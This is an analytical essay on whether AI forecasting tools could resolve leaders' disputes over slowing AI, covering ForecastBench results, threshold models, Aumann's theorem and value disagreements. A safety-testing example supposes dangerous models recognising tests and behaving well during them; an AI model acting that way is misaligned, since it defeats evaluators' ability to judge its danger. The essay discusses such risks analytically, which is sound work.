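# Whether better forecasts could settle disputes over the AI transition

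## The assumption behind funding AI forecasting tools

A forecasting tool is a system, human or AI, that gives probabilities for future events, which anyone can later score against what happened. Philanthropic funders have paid for such tools partly with the AI transition in mind, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work, research and decision support that people do now. The heads of companies and governments who will steer that transition disagree about how to do it. If they saw the future more accurately, the thinking goes, they would disagree less. Among the disputes still open at the end of 2026 are these:

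- Slowing frontier development, that is, work on the most capable models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted favourable responses from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. President Trump opposes writing any such thing into law: Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, took him to task for saying that AI needs no regulation.
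- Mandatory testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts testing and auditing among the five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, would leave discipline to product liability and have no approval regime, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).
- Chip exports. Amodei argued in January 2025 for strict controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure that May. The US government has since tightened them, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).
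- Racing China. Trump's administration gave its AI plan of July 2025 the title "Winning the Race". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had argued with two co-authors that March against a Manhattan Project for advanced AI.

Much of the dispute over the AI transition sounds like an argument about facts. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic." Amodei thinks the risks are serious enough that Anthropic has delayed a training run, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). One of them may be wrong about the size of the danger, and a good forecast ought to help with that.

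### From a forecast to a better outcome

Funders use the phrase "theory of change" for the chain of steps by which they expect a grant to lead to a better outcome. For forecasting tools, the chain is:

1. The tool forecasts well.
2. Leaders see its forecasts and trust them.
3. The leaders' beliefs converge.
4. Their policies converge.
5. Outcomes improve.

Funders and advocates state parts of this assumption themselves. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, holds that explicit probabilities make assumptions clearer ("probably" could mean 60% or 90%), let people measure accuracy, and can improve decisions over time. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, describes the step from trust to common beliefs most plainly. It says that AI systems with strong track records "could help to align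 expectations between parties" if people trusted them enough.

Forethought's researchers put forecasting among the tools that help people see what is coming. They list separate tools, for negotiation and for verifying treaties, for cases where local incentives keep groups from an outcome that would benefit everyone, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole chain of reasoning to them. Forecasting can also be useful without producing agreement. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, forecast the results of their own grants to improve their judgment, which doesn't require convincing anyone else.

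But a funder who wants the disputes above to shrink needs all five steps to hold, which is less likely than it looks. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. Much more is also known about some steps than others. Forecasters have measured accuracy to three decimal places, but trust is harder to measure. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI takes over more of the development work, the difficulty will move from building good tools to getting people to trust the right ones. Its researchers expect this to be easier for forecasting than for most tools, because forecasting produces a record that outsiders can read. Alexander (2026) says more bluntly in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that politicians are hard to convince, while the people most involved in AI safety are easy to convince. People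 also disagree about whether forecasting has yet changed any important decision.

The argument for funding AI forecasting tools depends most on two assumptions in the middle, which also get the least attention. The first is that people who disagree about AI will come to believe the same things when they see the same evidence. The second is that, if they do, they will then want the same policies.

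### Who has paid

Coefficient Giving has been a large backer of forecasting work. Its Forecasting Fund supported platforms, practical tools, research on methods, tournaments on questions related to Coefficient Giving's other concerns, and projects to bring forecasts into high-stakes decisions. Some of the tools used AI to make predictions better or cheaper. It also funded ForecastBench, now a leading test of AI forecasters, for three years. The fund closed on 30 March 2026, but Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

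Private money now also funds AI forecasting. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Cassi AI build forecasting systems, xAI and Google DeepMind enter theirs in public rankings, and the hedge fund Bridgewater has its own, which it described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). If companies will pay for accuracy anyway, philanthropists have to add value in other ways, by getting forecasts made on neglected questions and getting leaders to act on them.

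### How well the tools forecast

AI forecasters are measured against superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. An AI forecaster is usually a large language model inside a program that makes it do research before it answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has described Cassi AI's system. The program breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries, fetches recent material and drops anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets a final probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) cites an estimate by the forecasting platform Metaculus that adding this kind of program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. AI forecasters are attractive mainly for their low price.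 A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. ForecastBench then adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the score to a scale on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Half the questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. All the questions are about future events, so no model can have memorised the answers.

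Expert forecasters beat the best model when Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced ForecastBench in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*. Early in 2026 superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, roughly a year of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for that November. In July, earlier than projected, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The p-value for the top entry, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would appear about 41% of the time. The same entry was the first named system to rank above the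 superforecasters on market questions, and by 11 August it led there by 76.6 to 75.6.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting and so has a stake in the comparison, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. It said the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in practice they work in teams and revise. It added that the questions do not resemble those that decision-makers bring to the firm. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age, and it has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

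A different problem seems to me the more serious one for anybody interested in the AI transition, and it applies to humans as well.

ForecastBench's entrants see the market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who simply repeated that price would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models, which lack search tools, scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing. Matching superforecasters on market questions therefore partly means matching them at making small improvements to a crowd's forecast, and many questions about the AI transition have no crowd forecast to start from. The Bridgewater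 system's results are consistent with this. It matched superforecasters on ForecastBench and did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but its forecasts were useful when combined with that consensus.

Metaculus regularly updates its comparison of bots with human forecasters, and its results point the same way as the institute's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

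On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI tools forecast about as well as the best people. Both have done much worse at forecasting AI itself. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias.

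### When a shared forecast ends a dispute

A small model shows what a forecast would have to do. Take a leader deciding whether to back a slowdown in frontier development. The slowdown has a cost, *C*: medicines that come later, growth forgone. It also lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by some amount *d*. Call the loss from such a catastrophe *L*. The leader backs the slowdown if

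*d* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *d* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the leader's action threshold, the smallest cut in probability that makes the slowdown worth its price.

Suppose leader A thinks the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the slowdown, so A's threshold is 0.1 percentage points. Leader B thinks it would be twenty times as bad, so B's threshold is 5 points. A forecasts that the slowdown would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 points, and B forecasts a cut of 1 point. A's forecast is far above A's threshold and B's forecast is below B's threshold, so A supports the slowdown and B opposes it.

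If A and B both trust a forecasting tool and it forecasts a cut of 8%, B crosses the 5% line and supports the slowdown too, which ends the dispute. If it forecasts 3%, B triples their estimate and A lowers theirs by more than two-thirds, but neither changes sides, even though they now agree on the forecast. The same is true of any shared forecast between 0.1% and 5%. A forecast below 0.1% would also end the dispute, with both against the slowdown.

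The model uses the amount by which a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not the overall level of risk. This fits Amodei's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. But the reduction is harder to forecast than the level. Estimating it takes two conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some event or policy. The reduction is the chance of catastrophe without a slowdown minus the chance with one. Alexander reports that, about a year before his November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

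Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If governments slow AI down only after a frightening accident, catastrophe could be more likely in the worlds with a slowdown even though the slowdown itself helps. Leaders need to know a policy's causal effect, but nobody can rerun history with a different policy to measure it. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

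### What else could keep the leaders apart

With the model in hand, one can say more exactly what it would mean for a dispute to be about something other than facts.

A dispute is factual if it would end once both sides held the same probabilities. The dispute between A and B is factual if their shared forecast turns out to be 8%, but not if it turns out to be 3%. A funder may therefore not be able to tell which kind of dispute a tool is meant to settle until the tool has produced a forecast. The threshold also depends on factual questions, because the harm from a slowdown has to be forecast too, including how many years it would add to the search for a cure.

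In a value dispute, the sides agree on the probabilities but rank the outcomes differently. Someone who counts all the people who might have lived in later centuries will set *L* far higher, and therefore the threshold lower, than someone who counts only those alive today. Because this difference comes from whom they count, no forecast of the cut would remove it.

Risk appetite is how large a chance of disaster someone accepts for a given gain. The formula above assumes a leader who considers a 5% chance of losing twenty exactly as bad as losing one for certain, but many people do not. Multiplying the loss by a weight *k* accounts for caution and changes the threshold to *C* / (*k* × *L*). If B agreed with every number but gave disasters ten times their weight, B's threshold would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the shared forecast of 3%, which had left the dispute unresolved, would now settle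 it.

Strategic incentives are reasons to act that come from what rivals may do, or from what one stands to gain, whatever one believes about the risk. Suppose A and B agree that a joint slowdown would cut the risk by 8%. B keeps building because it suspects that A would too, and it estimates that stopping alone would cut the risk by only 1%. If each would stop provided the other did, they are in an assurance game and lack a guarantee that the other will stop. Self-interest can also affect the inequality, because a company may count its own lost revenue in *C* and only its own share of the catastrophe in *L*. Karpf raises a suspicion of this kind about Amodei, whose company he describes as winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

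A fifth possibility is that the leaders differ only over probabilities, but no forecast can settle the dispute in time. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe without a slowdown at 12% and B puts it at 2%. If nobody slows down, the chance of no catastrophe over the period is 98% on B's view and 88% on A's. That outcome would therefore favour B by odds of only about 1.1 to 1, which should change few minds. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for A's view, but it would come too late to use.

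Leaders would have to trust a tool's forecasts about the AI transition because of its record on other questions, ones that resolve within months. Forethought's researchers recognize the difficulty. Very long-run forecasts have a right answer, but it is hard to get at, so it is unclear how to train or check a system that makes them. Meanwhile, people will have to make decisions about the transition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. A tool's track record would take years to build, and the models it concerns would already be out of date while leaders were still being persuaded by it.

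## The case that the disputes are mostly about facts

Almost nobody in power wants AI systems to seize control of the world, and almost nobody wants humanity to die out. If either happens, the most likely reason is that somebody misjudged the danger. Lukas Finnveden makes this argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He calls such mistakes "unforced errors", a tennis term for points a player loses without pressure from the opponent.

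Finnveden first applies the argument to AI takeover, and thinks many powerful people underestimate that risk. If they could be expected to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, Finnveden's own probability of a takeover "would more than halve". (Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) The argument about extinction is similar. A few people might be willing to cause it, but Finnveden strongly suspects that everyone else could stop them.

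Halving the risk is a lot to expect from a change in beliefs alone, since it implies that, in Finnveden's view, more than half of the takeover risk exists because people misjudge it. Some of the remaining risk comes from races between countries, in which each side may see as large a gap between winning and losing as between losing and an AI takeover. Finnveden is fairly optimistic that even these races would stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. That is a high threshold for action, and a trusted forecast of 5% would fall well short of it.

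Forethought's newsletter has since repeated the point about unforced errors. The 2025 proposal described above, for AI forecasters that rival parties trust, offers a remedy for such errors. It came from two other Forethought writers, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

### Friedman's disinterested citizens

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar claim about economic policy in 1953, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (reprinted 1966). He wrote that policy disputes in the Western world "derive predominantly from different predictions about the economic consequences of taking action". He thought better economics could in principle remove these disputes, and he contrasted them with differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight".

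Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. Both sides want workers to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise the pay of the poor without eliminating enough jobs to cancel the gain, while opponents predict that it will eliminate so many jobs that poverty rises. Friedman thought the two sides would mostly agree if they learned how the law affects jobs and pay, although they might still differ over its political or social effects.

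He also thought that some disputes only look like clashes of objectives. Economists who quarrelled about how to steady the economy seemed to want different things, but he believed they mainly disagreed about what causes booms and slumps and what would cure them. The argument between Sacks and Amodei may be a little like this, even though it looks like a quarrel between a man who dislikes regulation and a man who wants more of it. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to slow down and ask for nothing in return, as Constantin reported, so he doesn't object to slower AI as such. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but he concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. How well a regulator would tell dangerous models from safe ones is a matter of prediction.

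However, Friedman limited his claim to "disinterested citizens", meaning people with no personal stake in the outcome, which excludes many disputes. A restaurant owner may oppose a minimum wage because it would raise the restaurant's wage bill, and no forecast of national employment will change that. Friedman acknowledged that self-proclaimed experts "can hardly all be regarded as disinterested", and that experts and laymen alike are tempted to reject findings when they dislike the policies that seem to follow. He also said his thesis should be accepted or rejected on the evidence, and economists have since tested it.

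The leaders who disagree about AI are far from disinterested. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy them more slowly in a slowdown. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting a $30 trillion market for its products. A version of Friedman's thesis might hold for voters, but they don't decide when to train the next model.

### What the leaders predict

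Still, the leaders do make opposed predictions, and not only about catastrophe. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Huang said the next month that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. In August Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models had similar abilities and none had gained a large lead by improving itself. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI keeps improving with computing power as it has "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

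Amodei and Huang are further apart on the danger. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later Huang dismissed predictions of extinction as irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. Amodei wrote in his June essay that the public worries about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real".

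Amodei's 25% and Huang's 0% are answers to different questions. Huang's figure is for the end of the world by a certain date. Amodei's is for the future going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying, and it had no date. Somebody could hold both views. A forecasting tool might help here even before it produces a forecast, because a question that can be scored has to name an event and a deadline. If Huang and Amodei both answered the same question, they might turn out to be closer than they sound, or just as far apart.

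A literal 0% would be a different sort of obstacle, because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Huang presumably meant that the chance is too small to bother with. But he doesn't seem eager for a better estimate. Scribner (2026) reported his remarks two days later under the title *Enough predictions*, a quotation from Huang.

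Friedman's thesis may fit AI better than it fits most subjects, partly because the stated beliefs are so far apart. If two leaders estimate the effect of a policy at 4% and 5%, correcting them will rarely change what either wants, and their disagreement probably has another source. If they estimate it at 0.1% and 10%, at least one of them must be far from the truth, and learning the correct figure may well change whether that leader would act.

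The subject is also new. People have had decades to make their views on taxes or abortion part of who they are, but few politicians had any view on AI takeover until recently. Party lines are still unsettled. Sacks, an adviser to a Republican president, wants companies to slow down voluntarily. Amodei thinks that testing models before release and controlling chip exports appeal to common sense across the political spectrum. He has a stake in believing this, though, and parties have quickly taken sides on new subjects before.

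Finnveden also argues for acting while the subject is new. People who believe they are right expect a good forecasting method to agree with them, so they may be willing to back one before seeing its forecasts. If they first learn that its forecasts contradict them, they may oppose it. A funder who wants Huang and Amodei to trust the same tool would do better to ask for their support before the tool's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is published.

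### Why honest people should end up agreeing

So far, the argument suggests only that the leaders hold different beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that supports the hope that the leaders could come to agree.

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates are equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before receiving any particular information. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

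Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which can be put as a card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Alice and Bob want to know the probability that the card is the 1 or the 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Both know the rules, and the card drawn is the 1.

Alice, who knows that the card is low, puts the probability at 1/2. Bob, who knows only that it isn't the 4, puts it at 1/3. Then they talk:

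1. Alice says "1/2". Bob learns nothing, since she would have said the same with a high card.
2. Bob says "1/3". He would have said "1" if the card were the 4, so now both know that they both know it isn't. Alice still has the 1 and the 2 to choose between, and stays at 1/2.
3. Alice says "1/2" again. This time it is news to Bob. With a high card she would now know that it was the 3, and would have said "0". So the card must be low.
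4. Bob moves to 1/2, and they agree.

Alice and Bob reach agreement just by repeating their estimates, without ever showing each other their evidence. The repetition is necessary, because both could have worked out the other's estimate before anyone spoke, and they still disagreed. Their estimates weren't yet common knowledge. For all Bob knew, the card was the 3, in which case Alice couldn't have told whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

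The proof is short. Call the event *E*, and let *S* be the set of all the possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's information divides *S* into pieces. Her estimate is common knowledge, so it has the same value, *a*, in every piece. The probability of *E* over the whole of *S* is an average of these equal values, so it is *a* as well. The same reasoning with Bob's pieces and his estimate, *b*, shows that the probability of *E* over *S* is *b*. They started from the same prior *p*, so both have calculated the same quantity:

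*a* = *p*(*E* and *S*) / *p*(*S*) = *b*.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that the length of the conversation depends on how closely the two people want to agree, and not on how much they know. A conversation about AI therefore need not take longer than one about a pack of four cards, though Aaronson had at first conjectured roughly the opposite. After exchanging about a thousand bits, as much as 125 characters of plain text, the two people would have less than a 10% chance of differing by more than ten percentage points.

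Aaronson also shows how odd this behaviour would look. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If the theorem's conditions hold, she should expect him to move to 90%, though what he knows that she doesn't could put him above or below that. Most people would guess that he'd move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

### Why the leaders don't

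By this reasoning, if Aumann's conditions held for Amodei and Huang, one short meeting should be enough for them to agree on the probabilities. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson examined which of these conditions matter and found that most can be relaxed. The two people don't have to be perfect reasoners, or be certain that the other is honest or has understood them. But if those doubts are small, the gap between their estimates should be small too.

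AI leaders have large doubts about each other's honesty. Huang said of the executives who warn about AI that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026). Anyone who agrees with him will learn almost nothing from Amodei's estimate of 25%. Huang's 0% is just as uninformative to people who think a chip seller has too much at stake to admit the danger. Aumann's theorem requires estimates to be common knowledge, and sharing them makes them common knowledge only if people trust each other.

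A shared prior is the condition that can't be relaxed. With different priors, two people can know each other's estimates perfectly and still disagree indefinitely, and economists and philosophers dispute whether such disagreement is ever rational. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) shows that people who are unsure how to interpret evidence can fail to agree even after seeing an unlimited amount of it.

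Safety testing shows how that could happen. Suppose two leaders both think a new model is 50% likely to be dangerous, and the model then passes a test. Both believe that 90% of safe models would pass. The first believes that only 20% of dangerous models would pass, and so lowers the estimate to about 18%. The second suspects that dangerous models can recognise a test and behave well in it, so that 95% of them would pass, and ends at about 51%, 33 points above the first.

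Cowen and Hanson think that most ordinary disagreement arises because people believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. People criticise this habit in others and excuse it in themselves, usually without noticing. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard they apply to everyone else, not that anyone is lying.

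If that is right, better facts may not end a dispute even when it is entirely about facts. An AI company's chief executive who trusts his own judgment over his rivals' has no obvious reason to defer to a forecasting tool, especially since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In a 2023 experiment, AI sceptics and worried experts examined each other's reasons, but their views moved only slightly closer.

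People can also keep believing they are better than others when they accept a correct forecast. *Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026) describes people who correctly predict how a whole group will do but disagree about who in it will do better than the others. In the same way, the heads of five AI companies could all accept that one of the five will cause a disaster, but each could be sure that it will be one of the other four and so see no reason to stop.

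Finnveden's argument can account for some of this. Finnveden agrees that political and self-serving motives distort what people believe, and doesn't expect them to go away by themselves. But when the evidence is clear, most people find it harder to believe what suits them and still think of themselves as truth-seekers. On this view, a good forecasting tool would help even with biased leaders, by leaving fewer questions unclear. It would help least with the probability of human extinction, because nobody can check that forecast in time.

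### When delay has a price

Even if the tool overcomes all of this and every leader comes to believe the same probabilities, Finnveden's argument relies on their shared wish to avoid a takeover or extinction. People who share that wish can still disagree about how much to give up for it, just as nearly all drivers want to avoid a fatal crash but choose different speeds.

Even the leaders most worried about AI take the harms of slowing it down seriously. Amodei wants drug regulators to move faster so that AI's medical benefits arrive sooner. Suppose that a year's slowdown would delay new medicines by a year, and three million people would die as a result. Extinction would kill about eight billion. A leader who counts only these deaths, and counts them equally, should accept the slowdown if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 3 million / 8 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points.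 This low threshold supports Finnveden's view. If delayed medicines were the only harm, nearly all leaders who agreed that a slowdown would do any real good would support one.

Slowing down has another drawback. Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and that AI in the wrong hands could make repression permanent. Suppose a second leader thinks that a year's slowdown by the democracies alone would add ten percentage points to the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship, and that such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction. This leader should refuse the slowdown unless it cuts the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points, which is more than a hundred times the first leader's threshold.

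Both leaders dread extinction, yet they would remain on opposite sides even if they both accepted a forecast of a one-point cut in that risk, like A and B earlier. Further forecasting might lead them to agree if it showed that the ten points should have been one-tenth of a point, but it couldn't establish whether a lasting dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, a tenth as bad, or worse.

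## The case that the disputes are about values

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson built a theory of moral argument around disputes that can continue after people agree on the facts. He reprinted a shorter version in *Facts and Values* (1963).

People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, as when two doctors blame different causes for an illness. They disagree in attitude when one is for something, the other is against it, and they can't both have their way. Stevenson's simplest example is two men who plan to dine together and prefer different restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a better example from his 1944 book, in which a boy called John wants to play football and his mother worries about the dangers. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

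Most real arguments mix disagreements about facts with disagreements in attitude. Stevenson imagined a union and a company arguing over pay, a case much like Friedman's minimum wage example. They may disagree about the cost of living or what the company can afford, but their attitudes determine which facts matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it won't change anybody's mind about wages now. Attitudes also determine when the argument stops. If the company agrees to pay more, the union will drop the subject of living costs, even if they still disagree about them. If they agree on every fact but the company still refuses to pay more, the argument will continue.

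Science can therefore settle a disagreement in attitude only so far as the attitudes depend on beliefs. They often do. A child who learns that a live coal burns no longer wants to touch it. But Stevenson thought that two people could share all their beliefs, make no mistakes in reasoning, and still want different things because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He didn't claim to know how often this happens. He thought it useful to argue as if shared facts would always lead to shared attitudes, because this keeps people looking for facts, but he saw no evidence that they would. Friedman, writing nine years after *Ethics and Language*, expected that in economic policy shared facts would mostly lead to shared attitudes.

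Stevenson also held that moral judgments express attitudes more than they describe facts. Many philosophers reject this, but who is right matters little here. Even if there are moral facts and A and B disagree about one, no event will show which of them is correct, so a forecasting tool can't build a track record on it.

### People alive now and people who might live later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has twice asked how long humanity should be willing to wait for advanced technology. His answers differ greatly, mostly because he counted different people each time.

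Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours. Assuming 10¹³ stars with ten billion people around each, he calculated that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades, wasting only a tiny part of the future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

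Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the people alive today. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he expects it to cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

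(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A third option is to wait, which gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk. But about 170,000 people die every day, and most of those who die during the wait would have lived for centuries after a successful launch. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who could put off a dangerous operation until surgeons improve, but might die first.

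Suppose that everyone accepts the same forecast. A launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. With a launch after *t* years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − risk at launch)

more years. The first part is the time that person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it goes well. Some results are:

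| Launch | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected years left, average person alive today | Chance that humanity survives the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| After 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 | 81.4% |
| After 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 | 93.0% |
| After 30 years | 0.8% | 677 | 99.2% |

According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay for people alive today is 8.1 months, and waiting ten years would shorten the average person's expected life by almost a century. The same ten years would cut the risk of extinction by 13 percentage points. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, that cut would justify a delay of more than 130 million years at Bostrom's 2003 rate. At that rate, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes at least a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, which in this example remains true for about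 160 years.

So one side would launch next summer and the other in the 2180s, and neither disputes a single probability.

People who count only the living can also disagree with each other. Suppose the agreed risk is 50% and research removes only a thousandth of it each year. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately is best if a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, waiting 142 years is best. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 and 40 years about 18, so the longer life no longer justifies a 50% risk. If people also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

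When to launch also depends on whose gains count most. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should generally want to launch sooner. But anyone who thinks people have had a full life by about 70 should want to wait considerably longer. Bostrom considers this view and rejects it.

In 2003 Bostrom already thought that anyone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind since. He also says the new calculations don't by themselves support any policy, though he sums up their practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing before using it widely.

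In *Full speed ahead!*, an angry reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks most people would find it absurd to trade even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a further disagreement about values, because it concerns who may take the gamble, whatever the odds.

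### Nations, liberty, present harms and successors

Trump's AI plan of July 2025 calls for the United States to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which means building faster than China. Three days after the plan's release, Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Li may have wanted influence more than shared control, but others clearly do want shared control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI.

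Two Americans could agree on how much shared control would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that it would end their country's lead, and still disagree about whether to accept it. The one who refuses believes the same forecasts but cares more about being first.

A global ban would also restrict people's freedom. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers research into better algorithms as well as the computers that run them, so governments would have to monitor researchers. The investor Peter Thiel told *The New York Times* in June 2025 that constant talk of existential risk could help a world government take power. Anyone who fears that as much as he does will oppose a strong global regulator, even if that means somewhat less safety. Bostrom also lists a slide towards totalitarianism among the dangers of enforcing a pause. Amodei seems torn, because he wants a government that can block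 dangerous models but worries that AI could make repression permanent. Stevenson regarded that kind of uncertainty as a disagreement with oneself.

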